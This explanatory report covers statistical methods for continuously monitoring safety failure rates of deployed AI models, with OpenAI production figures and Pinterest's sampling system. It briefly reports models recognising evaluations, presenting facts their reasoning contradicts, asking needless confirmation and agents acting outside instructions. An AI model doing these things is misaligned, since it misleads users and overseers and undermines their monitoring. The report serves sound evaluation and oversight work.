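# Continuous safety evaluation of deployed AI models: pooled samples and failure rates

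## What continuous evaluation of a deployed model measures

Continuous evaluation of a deployed AI model repeatedly measures how often the model breaks a stated safety rule while people are using it. Each day the developer samples the model's responses. A grader, which may be a person or another model with written instructions, labels each sampled response as a failure or not. The share of failures in the sample estimates the share among all responses. The developer pools several days' samples to get a steadier estimate to track over time.

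Testing a model before its release is the more established practice. Developers run the model on sets of prompts, often designed to be difficult, and report the scores in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives two reasons why this is not enough. The tests mostly take place in controlled settings that leave out the variety of real use, and a model may respond differently to the same prompt on different occasions.

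The failure rate can also change after release. The developer may release new model weights under the same product name, or it may keep the weights and rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message. Different people may start using the product, or existing users may find new uses for it.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues studied ChatGPT traffic for OpenAI and compared how much failure rates varied from week to week under one model with how much they changed from that model to its successor. The weekly variation was larger at the median across failure categories, but the change between models was larger among the categories that moved most. OpenAI was also updating system prompts and making other adjustments during those weeks, so the comparison doesn't show how much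 of the weekly variation came from users. Whatever the cause, a score from before release can go out of date while the model's name stays the same.

### The five parts of a failure rate

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of units. Two failure rates are comparable only if they use the same unit, population, period, grader and definition of failure.

Whether a response counts as a failure depends on the rule. Williams and colleagues track 20 categories of failure, from help with violent crime to "confirmation hacking", where the model asks for needless confirmation instead of doing the task. One response can fall into several categories, so adding up the 20 rates would count some responses more than once.

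The unit of a failure rate is what the denominator counts. It can be a turn (one response by the model), a conversation or a user, and the choice can change the result a great deal. In an invented example, four people use a model for a week and receive 100 responses in total, four of which are failures.

| User | Conversation | Turns | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 40 | 3 |
| Ben | 2 | 5 | 0 |
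| Ben | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Chloe | 4 | 20 | 0 |
| Chloe | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Dev | 6 | 20 | 0 |

The failure rate per turn is 4 in 100, or 4%. Two of the six conversations (33%) contain at least one failure, and two of the four users (50%) encountered one. Suppose that in the following week the four failures fall in conversations 1, 2, 4 and 6. The rate per turn is still 4%, but the rate per conversation has doubled to 67% and every user has encountered a failure. A dashboard that shows only the rate per turn would not show these increases.

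Failure rates per turn suit a developer who wants to know how often the model goes wrong, while rates per user are closer to what the public experiences. Converting between them requires knowing how failures cluster. For example, if conversations average ten turns and 10 in every 100,000 turns fail, scattered failures would affect close to 100 in every 100,000 conversations, but failures that come five to a conversation would affect only 20.

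The population is the set of responses that could have entered the sample, and the period is the span of days the sample comes from. Both can differ from what a reader assumes. Williams and colleagues measured ChatGPT traffic for four models. For the latest, GPT-5.4, the period ran from seven to 21 days after release, so the figure excludes the first week of use.

The definition should include the grader because a different grader would produce a different count from the same responses. Williams and colleagues had to recompute GPT-5's scores on a set of hard test prompts to compare them with those of later models, because OpenAI had changed its graders in the meantime. The count also depends on what the grader can see. Their category "fabricated facts" covers cases where the model presents something as true although its written reasoning indicates otherwise. A grader that saw only the final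 answer could not apply that rule.

### OpenAI's production measurements

OpenAI did this work to find out whether it could predict a new model's failure rates before release, mainly by replay, in which a model writes a new response to the opening of a past conversation. To check the predictions, the researchers measured what the released models did in real use, and those production measurements are the part of the work that matters for continuous evaluation.

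The data cover about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. About 700,000 come from two weeks of GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each come from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, over four to fourteen weeks. All are from the "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they respond. A GPT-5 model with fixed instructions for each category labelled only the last response in each conversation, so the paper reports its results as rates per 100,000 turns.

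For GPT-5.4, the most common failure was fabricated facts, at 322.3 per 100,000 turns, or about one turn in 310. Disallowed sexual content occurred at a rate of 110.2, harassment at 63.4, and unsafe responses about self-harm at 3.7. The rarest of the 20 categories, at 2.2, was the model writing in its reasoning that it was in an evaluation. This is more a warning sign than a harm, which is a reason to read the categories separately.

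Much of OpenAI's traffic was never eligible. The sample includes only users who allow OpenAI to use their data for improving its models. It leaves out

- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for organisations
- the API, through which other companies build the model into their own products
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent
- Temporary Chats, a separate ChatGPT mode
- conversations with file attachments
- OpenAI's own employees.

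The attachments are missing because the processing pipeline could not yet handle them. Williams and colleagues therefore describe their estimates as "most representative of this filtered slice of production traffic".

These exclusions narrow the claim, and a larger sample cannot fix that. People may choose temporary chats for subjects they would rather not leave on record, and failures may be more frequent there. Business users may ask for routine work and see fewer failures. The study has no data on either. Suppose, as an invented example, that the eligible traffic makes up 60% of all turns and fails 10 times in 100,000. If the other 40% fails 5 times in 100,000, the rate over all traffic is 8 in 100,000. If it fails 50 times, the rate is 26. Ten million more eligible turns would make the estimate for eligible traffic more precise but would not narrow the range from 8 to 26.

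So the self-harm figure of 3.7, for example, covers only conversations without attachments between opted-in ChatGPT users and one Thinking model from 12 to 26 March 2026, as judged by a GPT-5 grader. It supports comparisons with other measurements of the same kind of conversations. Applying it to ChatGPT as a whole, or to OpenAI's models wherever they run, would require evidence about the conversations it leaves out.

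### Counts, standard errors and confidence intervals

Suppose a grader reads *N* turns and labels *K* of them as failures. If each turn independently has the same chance *p* of being a failure, then *K* is a binomial count, like the number of heads in *N* tosses of a weighted coin. Williams and colleagues treat their counts this way. The natural estimate of *p* is *K*/*N*.

A second sample of the same size, from the same traffic, would contain a slightly different number of failures by luck alone. The standard error is the typical size of that difference between estimate and truth, and for a binomial count it is

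√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *N* ).

When failures are rare, 1 − *p* is close to 1, so the formula simplifies and the standard error of the count is about the square root of the count. At a rate of 3.7 per 100,000, a sample of 700,000 turns would contain about 26 failures. The standard error would be about 5 failures, or 0.7 per 100,000 turns.

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the estimate, here from roughly 2.3 to 5.1 per 100,000. The 95% means that if someone drew many samples and computed an interval from each, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true rate. Williams and colleagues plot the category rates with error bars of one standard error, so the 95% intervals are about twice as long as the bars.

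The same arithmetic applies to the weekly variation described earlier. GPT-5's sample of about 200,000 conversations covers some fourteen weeks, or around 14,000 conversations a week. At its self-harm rate of 5.6 per 100,000, an average week would contain less than one failure. A change from no failures one week to two the next would look large but mean nothing. Williams and colleagues dropped the weeks with the smallest samples, which helps, but in the rarer categories some of the weekly variation under a single model is probably noise.

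The standard error measures only the uncertainty from random sampling. A grader who misses half of the failures will miss half of them in a large sample too, so increasing the sample size will narrow the confidence interval around the wrong failure rate.

### Live samples and fixed prompts

A developer can also monitor a deployed model without reading users' conversations, by writing a set of test prompts, sending them to the live system every day and grading the responses. Like sampling live traffic, this produces a daily percentage, but it measures how often the model fails on the chosen prompts rather than estimating how often it fails in actual use.

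When the prompts and the grader stay the same, a change in score larger than chance allows must come from the system, meaning the weights, the system prompt, a filter or the serving software. A fixed set of prompts can also include situations that hardly ever occur in practice but would be grave if they did. A sample of live traffic can easily miss these. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. OpenAI's public summary of its research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives about one failure in 200,000 messages as the lowest rate its sampling could measure.

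Fixed prompts cannot measure how often a model fails in use. They are usually chosen because they are likely to cause failures, and nobody knows how often similar prompts occur in real traffic. For example, OpenAI tests each new model before release on "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models fail. GPT-5.2 produced disallowed sexual content less often than GPT-5.1 on this set (3.9% against 6.6%), but the production rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 turns. On extremism, all four models had a perfect score, so the set could not show any change, while the production rate ranged from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000 turns.

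Those are two of the worse cases. Across 27 comparisons between one model and the next, the fixed prompts gave the correct direction of change in the production rate 16 times. In the 13 comparisons where that rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they gave the correct direction 7 times. Thirteen is a small sample, and OpenAI built the prompt set to stress the model, not to forecast its traffic. Even so, a developer who relied on such a score to tell whether users were encountering more failures would have done little better than chance.

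A model may also recognise a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into real use and evaluations. It classed at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of traditional tests as evaluations, but only 5.4% of real conversations. A model's ability to tell the difference when asked makes a good score harder to trust, though it does not prove that the model behaves better under test. OpenAI points out that many of its tests use prompts from real traffic and so avoid the problem.

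A fixed set of prompts also has sampling error, because it is one of many sets that could have been chosen and some prompts are much harder than others. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), another NIST report, uses statistical models to estimate each prompt's difficulty and to split the variation in scores into its sources.

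Of the two designs, only live sampling estimates how often users encounter failures, and it can catch uses that no test author thought of. But when the failure rate rises, evaluators cannot tell from the live sample alone whether the model got worse or people began asking for riskier things. Live sampling also requires access to private conversations, so in practice the developer does the measuring.

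### The state of monitoring according to NIST

There is no agreed way yet to evaluate deployed models continuously. Rao and colleagues conclude in their report (NIST AI 800-4, March 2026) that best practices, validated methods and even a common vocabulary are still at an early stage. The report is based on three workshops in spring 2025 and a review of 87 papers. It sorts monitoring into six kinds: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. A safety failure rate fits most easily under functionality, which covers whether a system continues to work as intended, though it also relates to several of the others.

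Several of the gaps they list are directly relevant to failure rates. Practitioners lack trusted standards for methods and tools, and have no settled way to establish a baseline or decide how large a departure from it should trigger a review. They find it hard to detect drift, the gradual change in a system's inputs or performance. Reliable labels to check a grader against often arrive late, cost too much or do not exist. How often to measure is also an open question, and one workshop participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Another said that recording the uncertainty of monitoring results was "underappreciated, in fact, ignored".

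Remarks like these are the views of workshop participants, which NIST collected without testing. The literature review also stopped in June 2025, a year before OpenAI published its production rates. The list of what practitioners could not yet do is still useful, and the later federal documents have resolved few of the items on it.

Those documents mostly concern security and single incidents. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that it says supports a move to continuous monitoring and updating in AI security. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) set out ten voluntary practices for cases in which highly capable AI agents act outside their instructions during training or evaluation. They include monitoring for unexpected activity and validating the monitors, and the document says the practices may also apply to those who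 deploy such agents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which followed on 2 November, names monitoring and evidence collection as areas for future work ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, workshop participants discussed how conventional network and device monitoring may miss a change in a model's behaviour.

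## How samples are drawn and graded

The simplest sample gives every turn the same chance of selection. A developer can draw one without knowing in advance how many turns the day will have. Its software assigns each turn a random number between 0 and 1 as it arrives and keeps the 10,000 turns with the lowest numbers so far. The turns kept at the end of the day are a uniform sample of that day's traffic.

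Each unit counted in the denominator must have an equal chance of being sampled. In the earlier example of Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev, 4% of turns were failures. If the developer picked a conversation at random and graded one random turn from it, 4.6% of the graded turns would be failures on average, because Ben's failure happened in a conversation of only five turns. OpenAI's production measurements also use one turn per conversation, the last one, so a long conversation counts no more than a short one.

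Uniform sampling needs no correction afterwards, but when failures are rare, almost all the labeled turns are ordinary. At OpenAI's rate for unsafe responses about self-harm, 3.7 per 100,000 turns, a grader reads about 27,000 turns for each failure it finds. Evaluators who test models before release have the same problem. According to *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), two thousand runs per model typically produce no failures, so they don't show how rare failures are or whether one model fails less often than another.

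### Sampling more where failures are likely

A developer with some idea of where the failures are can use more of its labels there. In stratified sampling, the developer divides the turns into groups, called strata, and samples each group at its own rate.

In an invented example, a model produces a million turns in a day, and 500 of them are failures. A cheap classifier marks 20,000 turns as high-risk, and these include 400 of the failures. The developer grades one in ten of the high-risk turns and one in a hundred of the others. With average luck, it gets these counts:

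| Group | Turns | Failures | Chance of selection | Turns graded | Failures found | Failures found ÷ chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 20,000 | 400 | 1 in 10 | 2,000 | 40 | 400 |
| Other | 980,000 | 100 | 1 in 100 | 9,800 | 1 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 500 | | 11,800 | 41 | 500 |

The graded sample has 41 failures in 11,800 turns, or 347 per 100,000, which is about seven times the true rate of 50. The sample rate is too high because high-risk turns, where failures are more common, were sampled more heavily. To correct for this, the developer weights each failure by the inverse of its turn's chance of being sampled. The 40 failures from the high-risk group each had a one in ten chance, so each counts as 10. The one failure from the other group had a one in a hundred chance, so it counts as 100. The total is 500, which matches the true number of failures.

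This method works even if the classifier is poor. A poor classifier leaves more failures in the large group, where each one found counts as a hundred, so the estimate is noisier but still right on average. The method fails if some turns have no chance of selection. A developer who graded only high-risk turns would estimate about 400 failures, however many turns it graded, and could not tell from the sample that it had missed the other 100.

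A uniform sample of 11,800 turns would contain about six failures, so the stratified sample finds seven times as many. However, the standard error falls only from about 21 to about 12 per 100,000 turns, which a uniform sample could match with about three times as many labels. Most of the remaining error comes from the single failure in the large group. The sample could easily have included none or two from that group, and the estimate would then have been 400 or 600 failures.

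The developer can also give each turn its own chance of selection, in proportion to a risk score. Suppose that a single draw picks turn *j* with probability *q*ⱼ, and let *y*ⱼ be 1 if that turn is a failure and 0 if it isn't. For whichever turn comes up, the developer records *y*/*q*. The average of this number over many draws is

Σ *q*ⱼ × (*y*ⱼ / *q*ⱼ) = Σ *y*ⱼ,

where the sum runs over every turn in the traffic. The probabilities cancel and leave the total number of failures. Dividing by the number of turns gives the failure rate. Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz published this estimator in 1943, and it still carries their names.

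### Effective sample size

Unequal weights have a cost, because a few heavily weighted turns can dominate the estimate. The statistician Leslie Kish devised a common measure of this cost. If *a* is the weight of each sampled turn (one divided by its chance of selection), the effective sample size is

(Σ *a*)² / Σ *a*².

Four turns with equal weights have an effective sample size of 4. If the weights are 1, 1, 1 and 7, the formula gives 100/52, or about 1.9, so the four turns provide about as much information as two equally weighted turns.

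For the stratified sample above, Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of about 10,200, which is less than the 11,800 turns graded. But for estimating the failure rate, that sample is as good as a uniform one of about 36,000. The formula uses only the weights, so it is accurate only when they are unrelated to whether a turn is a failure. Risk-based sampling deliberately relates the two, so that most failures in the sample have small weights. Kish's figure is still useful for detecting when a few turns carry too much weight, but it can badly understate the precision of a risk-based sample.

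### Pinterest's daily system

The best-documented system of this kind measures content that users post, not the output of a model. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates each day what share of all views went to content that breaks a given policy. Pinterest has run the system for over a year in several policy areas. It keeps the actual rates confidential and publishes only relative results.

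Pinterest measures violation rates from samples rather than user reports because many people don't report the violating content they see, and some seek it out. Across policies, these rates correlate only weakly with confirmed reports.

Each item starts with two numbers: *C*, its views that day, and *s*, a risk score from the safety models that Pinterest already runs. Its sampling weight is

*w* = *C*^ν × (*s*^γ + ε).

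The exponents ν and γ set how strongly views and risk affect an item's chance of selection. If both are 0, every item has the same chance. If ν is 1 and γ is 0, only views matter. Pinterest sets both to 1, so an item with twice the views or twice the risk score has about twice the chance. The small constant ε gives every item some chance, and an item without a score gets a substitute, such as the day's median score.

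To draw the sample, the software picks a random number *U* between 0 and 1 for each item, computes −log(*U*)/*w*, and keeps the items with the lowest results. This is a weighted version of the uniform sampling method described above, and it also works on a stream without storing all of it. Published examples of daily budgets range from 10,000 to 100,000 labels per policy area.

The estimate is a ratio, where *y* is 1 for an item that breaks the policy and *q* is the item's chance of selection:

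Σ (*C* × *y* / *q*) / Σ (*C* / *q*).

The numerator estimates views of violating items, and the denominator estimates total views. Pinterest also stores each sampled item's views by country, place on the site and age of the content, so it can use one set of labels to estimate a rate for each group. The estimates for smaller groups have wider uncertainty intervals.

The risk score affects only which items go to the grader. It is never used as a label, so a change in what Pinterest's moderation removes doesn't alter how the system measures what is left. When the company replaces the scoring model, it runs the old and new models side by side and checks that the two estimates agree within their uncertainty. The differences so far have been modest changes in interval width.

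In production, adding the risk score raised the share of violating items in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas, for the same number of labels. Pinterest compared these samples with ones weighted by views, so the figures do not show the gain over a uniform sample. They also measure the increase in violating items found, and precision improves by less, as the stratified example showed.

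Dobi and colleagues measured how γ affects precision in a simulation with 300,000 items, of which 0.5% broke the rule. For each setting, they drew 500 samples of 10,000 items. Raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the share of violating items in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the 95% interval by about 46%. Raising γ to 2 narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%. At γ = 4, a fifth of the sample was violating, but the interval was 2.9 times wider than at γ = 1.

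The weights spread out quickly as γ rises. At γ = 1, an item with a score of 0.9 is nine times as likely to enter the sample as an equally popular item with a score of 0.1. At γ = 4, it is more than 6,500 times as likely. Violating items with low scores then hardly ever enter the sample, and when one does, its weight dominates the estimate. Dobi and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest γ that yields enough violating items.

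The same simulation shows the limits of Kish's formula. At γ = 4, the effective sample size fell to about 1% of the labels, which was a correct warning. But at γ = 1 it was 43%, compared with 100% when sampling depended only on views. That drop implies an interval about 50% wider, but the interval was actually much narrower. When the researchers deliberately made the risk score worse, the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average and the intervals widened by 27% and 63%, but the effective sample size hardly changed. Pinterest's dashboards therefore also track the number of violating items in the sample.

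Most of this would also apply to a chat model. A response usually has one reader, so *C* is 1 for every turn and the weight depends only on the risk score. The developer would need a risk score for every eligible turn, including those that are never graded, so the model that produces the scores has to use little compute.

### Risk scores for model output

It is less clear how well a score can pick out failures by a language model. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) reports an experiment on two models, Qwen and Gemma. The researchers ran each test prompt five times, set aside those that had already produced an unsafe response, and used a classifier to rank the rest by risk. They then continued to 150 runs per prompt. For Qwen, 40.8% of the prompts in the riskiest tenth eventually produced a failure, compared with 16.0% of all the remaining prompts. For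 Gemma, the figures were 7.1% and 3.8%.

These scores raised the share of failures by factors of about 2.5 and 1.9, well below Pinterest's 6 to 11. The task was harder because the researchers had already removed the prompts that failed most readily, and they counted prompts that ever fail rather than individual failing responses. A score that also used the response might do better.

*Meet LASER*, a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, describes the company's method, "Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively". LASER combines logistic classifiers and reasoning models to identify "high-value data for evaluation". An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and similar texts have similar numbers. A logistic classifier turns those numbers into a probability, using little enough compute to run on a great many conversations. A reasoning model is slower and uses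 more compute. The word "recursively" suggests a loop in which the reasoning model labels some conversations, the classifier learns from the labels, and the classifier's scores determine which conversations to label next.

*GPT-4o as the Gold Standard* (2024) describes an earlier system that gives an idea of the savings, although it was built for a different purpose. The system trains a cheap filter to imitate GPT-4o's judgements about which texts are suitable for training a language model. An algorithm picks the most informative texts for GPT-4o to judge, which takes less than a sixth as many judgements as random selection.

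Finding failures is different from estimating how often they occur. A loop that always takes the most suspicious conversations will find many failures, but it never selects unsuspicious ones, so its results can't be used to estimate a failure rate. If the loop instead draws conversations at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores, and records those probabilities, the rate can be estimated by dividing by them as before. LASER's stated aim is to identify valuable data, which requires only finding failures. A developer that wanted a failure rate from such a method would also have to record the probabilities.

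### Errors by the grader

The developer has to grade the sample it draws. Pinterest gives each item to a language model that can read images and text, along with an expert-reviewed description of the policy. The model returns a label, a short reason and its confidence. This costs about 95% less per label than human review and takes less than a day. Before Pinterest measures a new policy area, it compares the model's results with the majority vote of three human reviewers, and goes ahead only if the difference is within a set limit.

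No grader is perfect, and two numbers describe its mistakes. The recall, *r*, is the share of real failures that it catches. The false positive rate, *f*, is the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly flags. If θ is the true failure rate, the measured rate is

*m* = *r*θ + *f*(1 − θ).

When failures are rare, *f* matters far more than *r*. Suppose that θ is 0.1%, the grader catches 90% of failures, and it wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable turns (*f*). A million turns then contain 1,000 failures, of which the grader flags 900. It also flags 999 of the 999,000 acceptable turns. Slightly more than half of the flagged turns are actually acceptable, and the measured rate is 0.19%, almost double the true rate.

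With this grader, the two kinds of error would cancel out at a true rate of about 1%. The measured rate is too high when the true rate is below that point and too low when it is above.

False positives also make changes in the failure rate look smaller. If the true rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, this grader's measured rate rises from 0.19% to 0.28%, an increase of less than half, because the rate of false flags stays almost constant.

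A low measured rate limits how high *f* can be. If a grader flags 3.7 turns in 100,000, as OpenAI's did for self-harm, it can't be wrongly flagging more than about 3.7 in 100,000. But most of the flags could still be wrong. A person could read the 26 or so flagged turns in the GPT-5.4 sample in an afternoon. Finding the failures that the grader missed is much harder, because they could be anywhere among the other turns.

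At Pinterest, experts who check false positives typically find borderline content that stops just short of breaking the policy, and rarely find harmless content. The same might be true of a model's responses. A rise in false positives could then mean that something had got worse, but not that more responses broke the rule, which is what the failure rate is meant to measure.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

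If the developer knows *r* and *f*, it can work backwards from the measured rate to the true one. Multiplying out the formula above gives *m* = *f* + (*r* − *f*)θ. Solving for θ gives

θ = (*m* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, where the same problem arises. In the example, it gives (0.19% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), which is the true rate of 0.1%.

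The developer has to estimate *r* and *f* from turns that people have checked, which makes the corrected failure rate uncertain. Suppose people confirm that 10,000 turns are acceptable, and the grader had flagged 10 of them. The estimate of *f* is 0.1%, but with so few false flags, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.04% to 0.16%. The corrected failure rate could then be anywhere from about 0.03% to 0.17%. If the grader had flagged 20 of the 10,000, the corrected rate would have been negative.

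The approximate variance of the corrected rate shows where the instability comes from:

[ Var(*m*) + θ² Var(*r*) + (1 − θ)² Var(*f*) ] / (*r* − *f*)².

For a rare failure, θ² is tiny, so uncertainty about *r* hardly affects the corrected rate, while uncertainty about *f* carries into it almost in full. The correction is therefore unstable when *m* is close to *f*, because it subtracts one uncertain number from another of about the same size. It is also unstable when *r* is close to *f*, because the grader can barely tell failures from acceptable responses and the small denominator magnifies every error. The best protection against the first problem is to have people check many acceptable turns. This is tedious, but it determines how well the developer knows *f*.

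Pinterest usually reports the uncorrected rate and tracks the two error rates. It applies the correction when *f* reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between the grader and human reviewers approaches the smallest change the company wants to detect. Leaving the rate uncorrected otherwise avoids adding noise to the daily figure when the bias is small. For the rarest failures, though, *f* would have to be extremely low to stay under a tenth of the measured rate, and confirming that would take a very large number of human labels.

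The turns that humans check must also represent the traffic being measured. A grader may make more mistakes on risky or unusual turns, so its error rates on a convenient set of clear examples may not apply to that traffic. Pinterest draws its validation items from the same weighted sample as the measurement and corrects for the weighting by dividing by the same selection probabilities.

### Prediction-powered inference

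Prediction-powered inference also combines an automated grader with a few human labels, but it doesn't require estimating *r* and *f*. The grader labels every sampled turn, and people label a random subset. The estimate is the average automated label over all the turns, plus the average of the human label minus the automated label over the subset.

Suppose the grader labels 10,000 turns and flags 300 of them as failures, or 3%. People then label a random sample of 500 of those turns. The grader had flagged 20 of the 500. The people confirm 14 of those, reject 6 and find one failure that the grader missed, for a total of 15. The grader therefore overcounted by 5 in 500, or one percentage point, so the corrected estimate of the failure rate is 3% − 1% = 2%.

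The human labels alone would have given an estimate of 3% (15 in 500). The combined estimate is lower because the grader flagged 4% of the subset but only 3% of all the turns, which suggests that the subset happened to contain more failures than usual. The standard error falls from about 0.8 to about 0.5 percentage points, roughly the same reduction as doubling the number of human labels would give.

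The method's estimate is right on average even with a bad grader, as long as the human labels are correct and the subset is random. A bad grader only makes the estimate less precise, though if it disagrees with people often enough, the human labels alone would give a better estimate. The check also uses current turns, while a Rogan–Gladen correction with old values of *r* and *f* assumes that the grader makes the same mistakes as before.

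glide's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for a statistics library, demonstrates the approach on simulated data. Each week, a language model judges 100 conversations for hallucinations (false statements that the model presents as fact), and people review 20 of them. The true rate is 28%, and the simulated judge reports ten points too many on average. After 50 weeks and 1,000 human reviews, the corrected running average was 29.9%, close to the true rate and well below the 38% that the judge would report on its own.

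But a failure can be much rarer than 28%. At a true rate of 0.1%, those 1,000 reviews would contain about one. The developer can do better by sampling turns for human review unequally, too. In an invented example, a grader flags 190 of 100,000 turns, and people read all 190 plus 1,000 of the unflagged turns. Reading the flagged turns removes all the false positives. Each missed failure found among the 1,000 represents about 100 in the whole sample, but if the grader missed only ten in total, people will probably find none. Human review can therefore correct for false positives with few labels, but estimating how many rare failures the grader misses takes a great many.

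### When the grader changes

A changing error is more dangerous for continuous evaluation than a steady one, which at least allows comparisons over time. In the earlier example, suppose that a new version of the grader halves the false positive rate to 0.05% and still catches 90% of failures. The measured rate falls by about a quarter, from 0.19% to 0.14%, even though the deployed model is no safer than before.

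Graders can differ widely. Dobi and colleagues tested several language models on the same expert-labelled items and compared each model with a single trained human reviewer. In one policy area, Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall was 4 percentage points higher than the reviewer's, and Claude Opus 4.6's was 14 points lower. A company that switched from Gemini to Claude would find noticeably fewer violations in the same content.

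Changing the instructions or settings can also shift the measured rate, even if the grading model stays the same. GPT-5.4's recall was 8 points below the reviewer's in its high-reasoning setting and 2 points above when it had the complete policy document. A single human reviewer is also an imperfect standard, since the majority vote of three reviewers was closer to the experts' labels.

The simplest protection is to pin the grader, which means fixing its version and instructions so they change only when the developer decides. Pinterest does this where it can, but suppliers update their models. A pinned grader can also become less accurate, lowering *r*, if the traffic changes, for example when people start using slang it doesn't recognise.

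Repeated comparison with human labels can catch both problems. Pinterest sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers, which checks the grader on current content. It also periodically tests the grader on refreshed sets of expert-labelled items. Testing an old and a new grader on the same set makes it easier to see whether the grader has changed.

When the developer replaces the grader, it can run the new one on old samples. Both graders then judge the same turns, so any difference between their rates comes from the graders, not the deployed model. The developer can also replace the old labels with the new ones, so that the whole chart uses a single grader. Pinterest can do this because it keeps each sampled item's identity, weight and label, along with the versions of the grader, instructions and policy.

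To regrade a chat model's past samples, the developer must keep the conversations, but privacy rules or its own promises may require it to delete them. The developer can instead run the old and new graders on the same new traffic for a while before retiring the old one. This shows how much the new grader changes the measured failure rate, but only for traffic from that period.

Pinterest is suspicious of sudden rises in the measured violation rate because grader errors tend to push the rate up when violations are rare. After an alert, the system grades the same items again, and experts check those that contributed most to the rise before the company accepts it as real. In many policy areas, the grader's decisions and changes in what people post explain more of the daily variation than sampling error does. Pinterest smooths the daily figures with a seven-day average, but that would not correct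 the errors of a grader that had started to misapply the policy.

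## How precisely a rare failure can be measured

The precision of a measured failure rate depends mainly on how many failures the sample contains. The standard error of a count of *k* failures is about √*k*, so the relative standard error is about 1/√*k*. Four failures give a relative standard error of about 50%, whether the grader found them in ten thousand turns or a million.

At a true rate of 5 failures per 100,000 turns, a grader finds one failure in every 20,000 turns on average:

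| Failures found | Relative standard error | Turns needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20,000 |
| 4 | 50% | 80,000 |
| 25 | 20% | 500,000 |
| 100 | 10% | 2 million |
| 400 | 5% | 8 million |

Measuring a failure rate of 5 per 100,000 turns with a relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures, or 2 million turns. Even then, the 95% interval runs from about 4 to 6 per 100,000. Halving the error takes four times as many turns, and measuring a failure that is ten times rarer with the same relative error takes ten times as many.

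One sample can therefore measure some categories well and others badly. OpenAI's 700,000 turns from GPT-5.4 contained about 2,260 fabricated facts, which gives a relative standard error of 2%, but only about 15 cases of the model writing that it was in an evaluation, which gives an error of about 25%. The samples from earlier models were smaller, with about 200,000 turns each from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The extremism rate fell from 2.0 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.1 to 0.8 for GPT-5.2, or from about four failures to one or two. Williams and colleagues count this among the 13 large changes on which they compared forecasting methods, although two equally safe models would often differ by that much.

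### Intervals for small counts

The normal interval is the estimated failure rate plus or minus two standard errors. It works when the sample contains many failures but is unreliable when it contains few. If the sample contains no failures, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, as if the model could never fail. If it contains one, the interval extends below zero.

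Three other methods are common. The Wilson interval includes a candidate rate if the observed count lies within 1.96 standard errors of the count expected at that rate. Unlike the normal interval, it uses the candidate rate to calculate the standard error, so the standard error isn't zero when the observed count is zero.

The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. It excludes a candidate rate only if that rate would produce a count at least as high as the observed one less than 2.5% of the time, or a count at least as low less than 2.5% of the time.

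The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. It starts with a Beta(½, ½) distribution over possible failure rates, which becomes Beta(*K* + ½, *N* − *K* + ½) after *K* failures in *N* turns. The interval is the middle 95% of the updated distribution, with the lower end set to 0 when there are no failures.

The table shows the four 95% intervals for a sample of 100,000 turns, in failures per 100,000. The last column is the chance that a sample's interval contains the true rate when that rate is 5 per 100,000.

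| Method | 0 failures | 1 failure | 5 failures | Chance of containing a true rate of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 to 0 | −1.0 to 3.0 | 0.6 to 9.4 | 87% |
| Wilson | 0 to 3.8 | 0.2 to 5.7 | 2.1 to 11.7 | 96% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0 to 3.7 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 1.6 to 11.7 | 98% |
| Jeffreys | 0 to 2.5 | 0.1 to 4.7 | 1.9 to 11.0 | 93% |

The normal interval misses the true rate about 13% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Most of those misses happen when the sample contains unusually few failures by chance. The estimate is then too low and the interval too short, so the model looks safer than it is. Clopper–Pearson intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but they are often wider than necessary. Wilson and Jeffreys intervals usually contain it closer to 95% of the time, sometimes a little less. The choice matters less as failures accumulate.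 At 100 failures, the normal interval runs from 80 to 120 and the Clopper–Pearson interval from 81 to 122.

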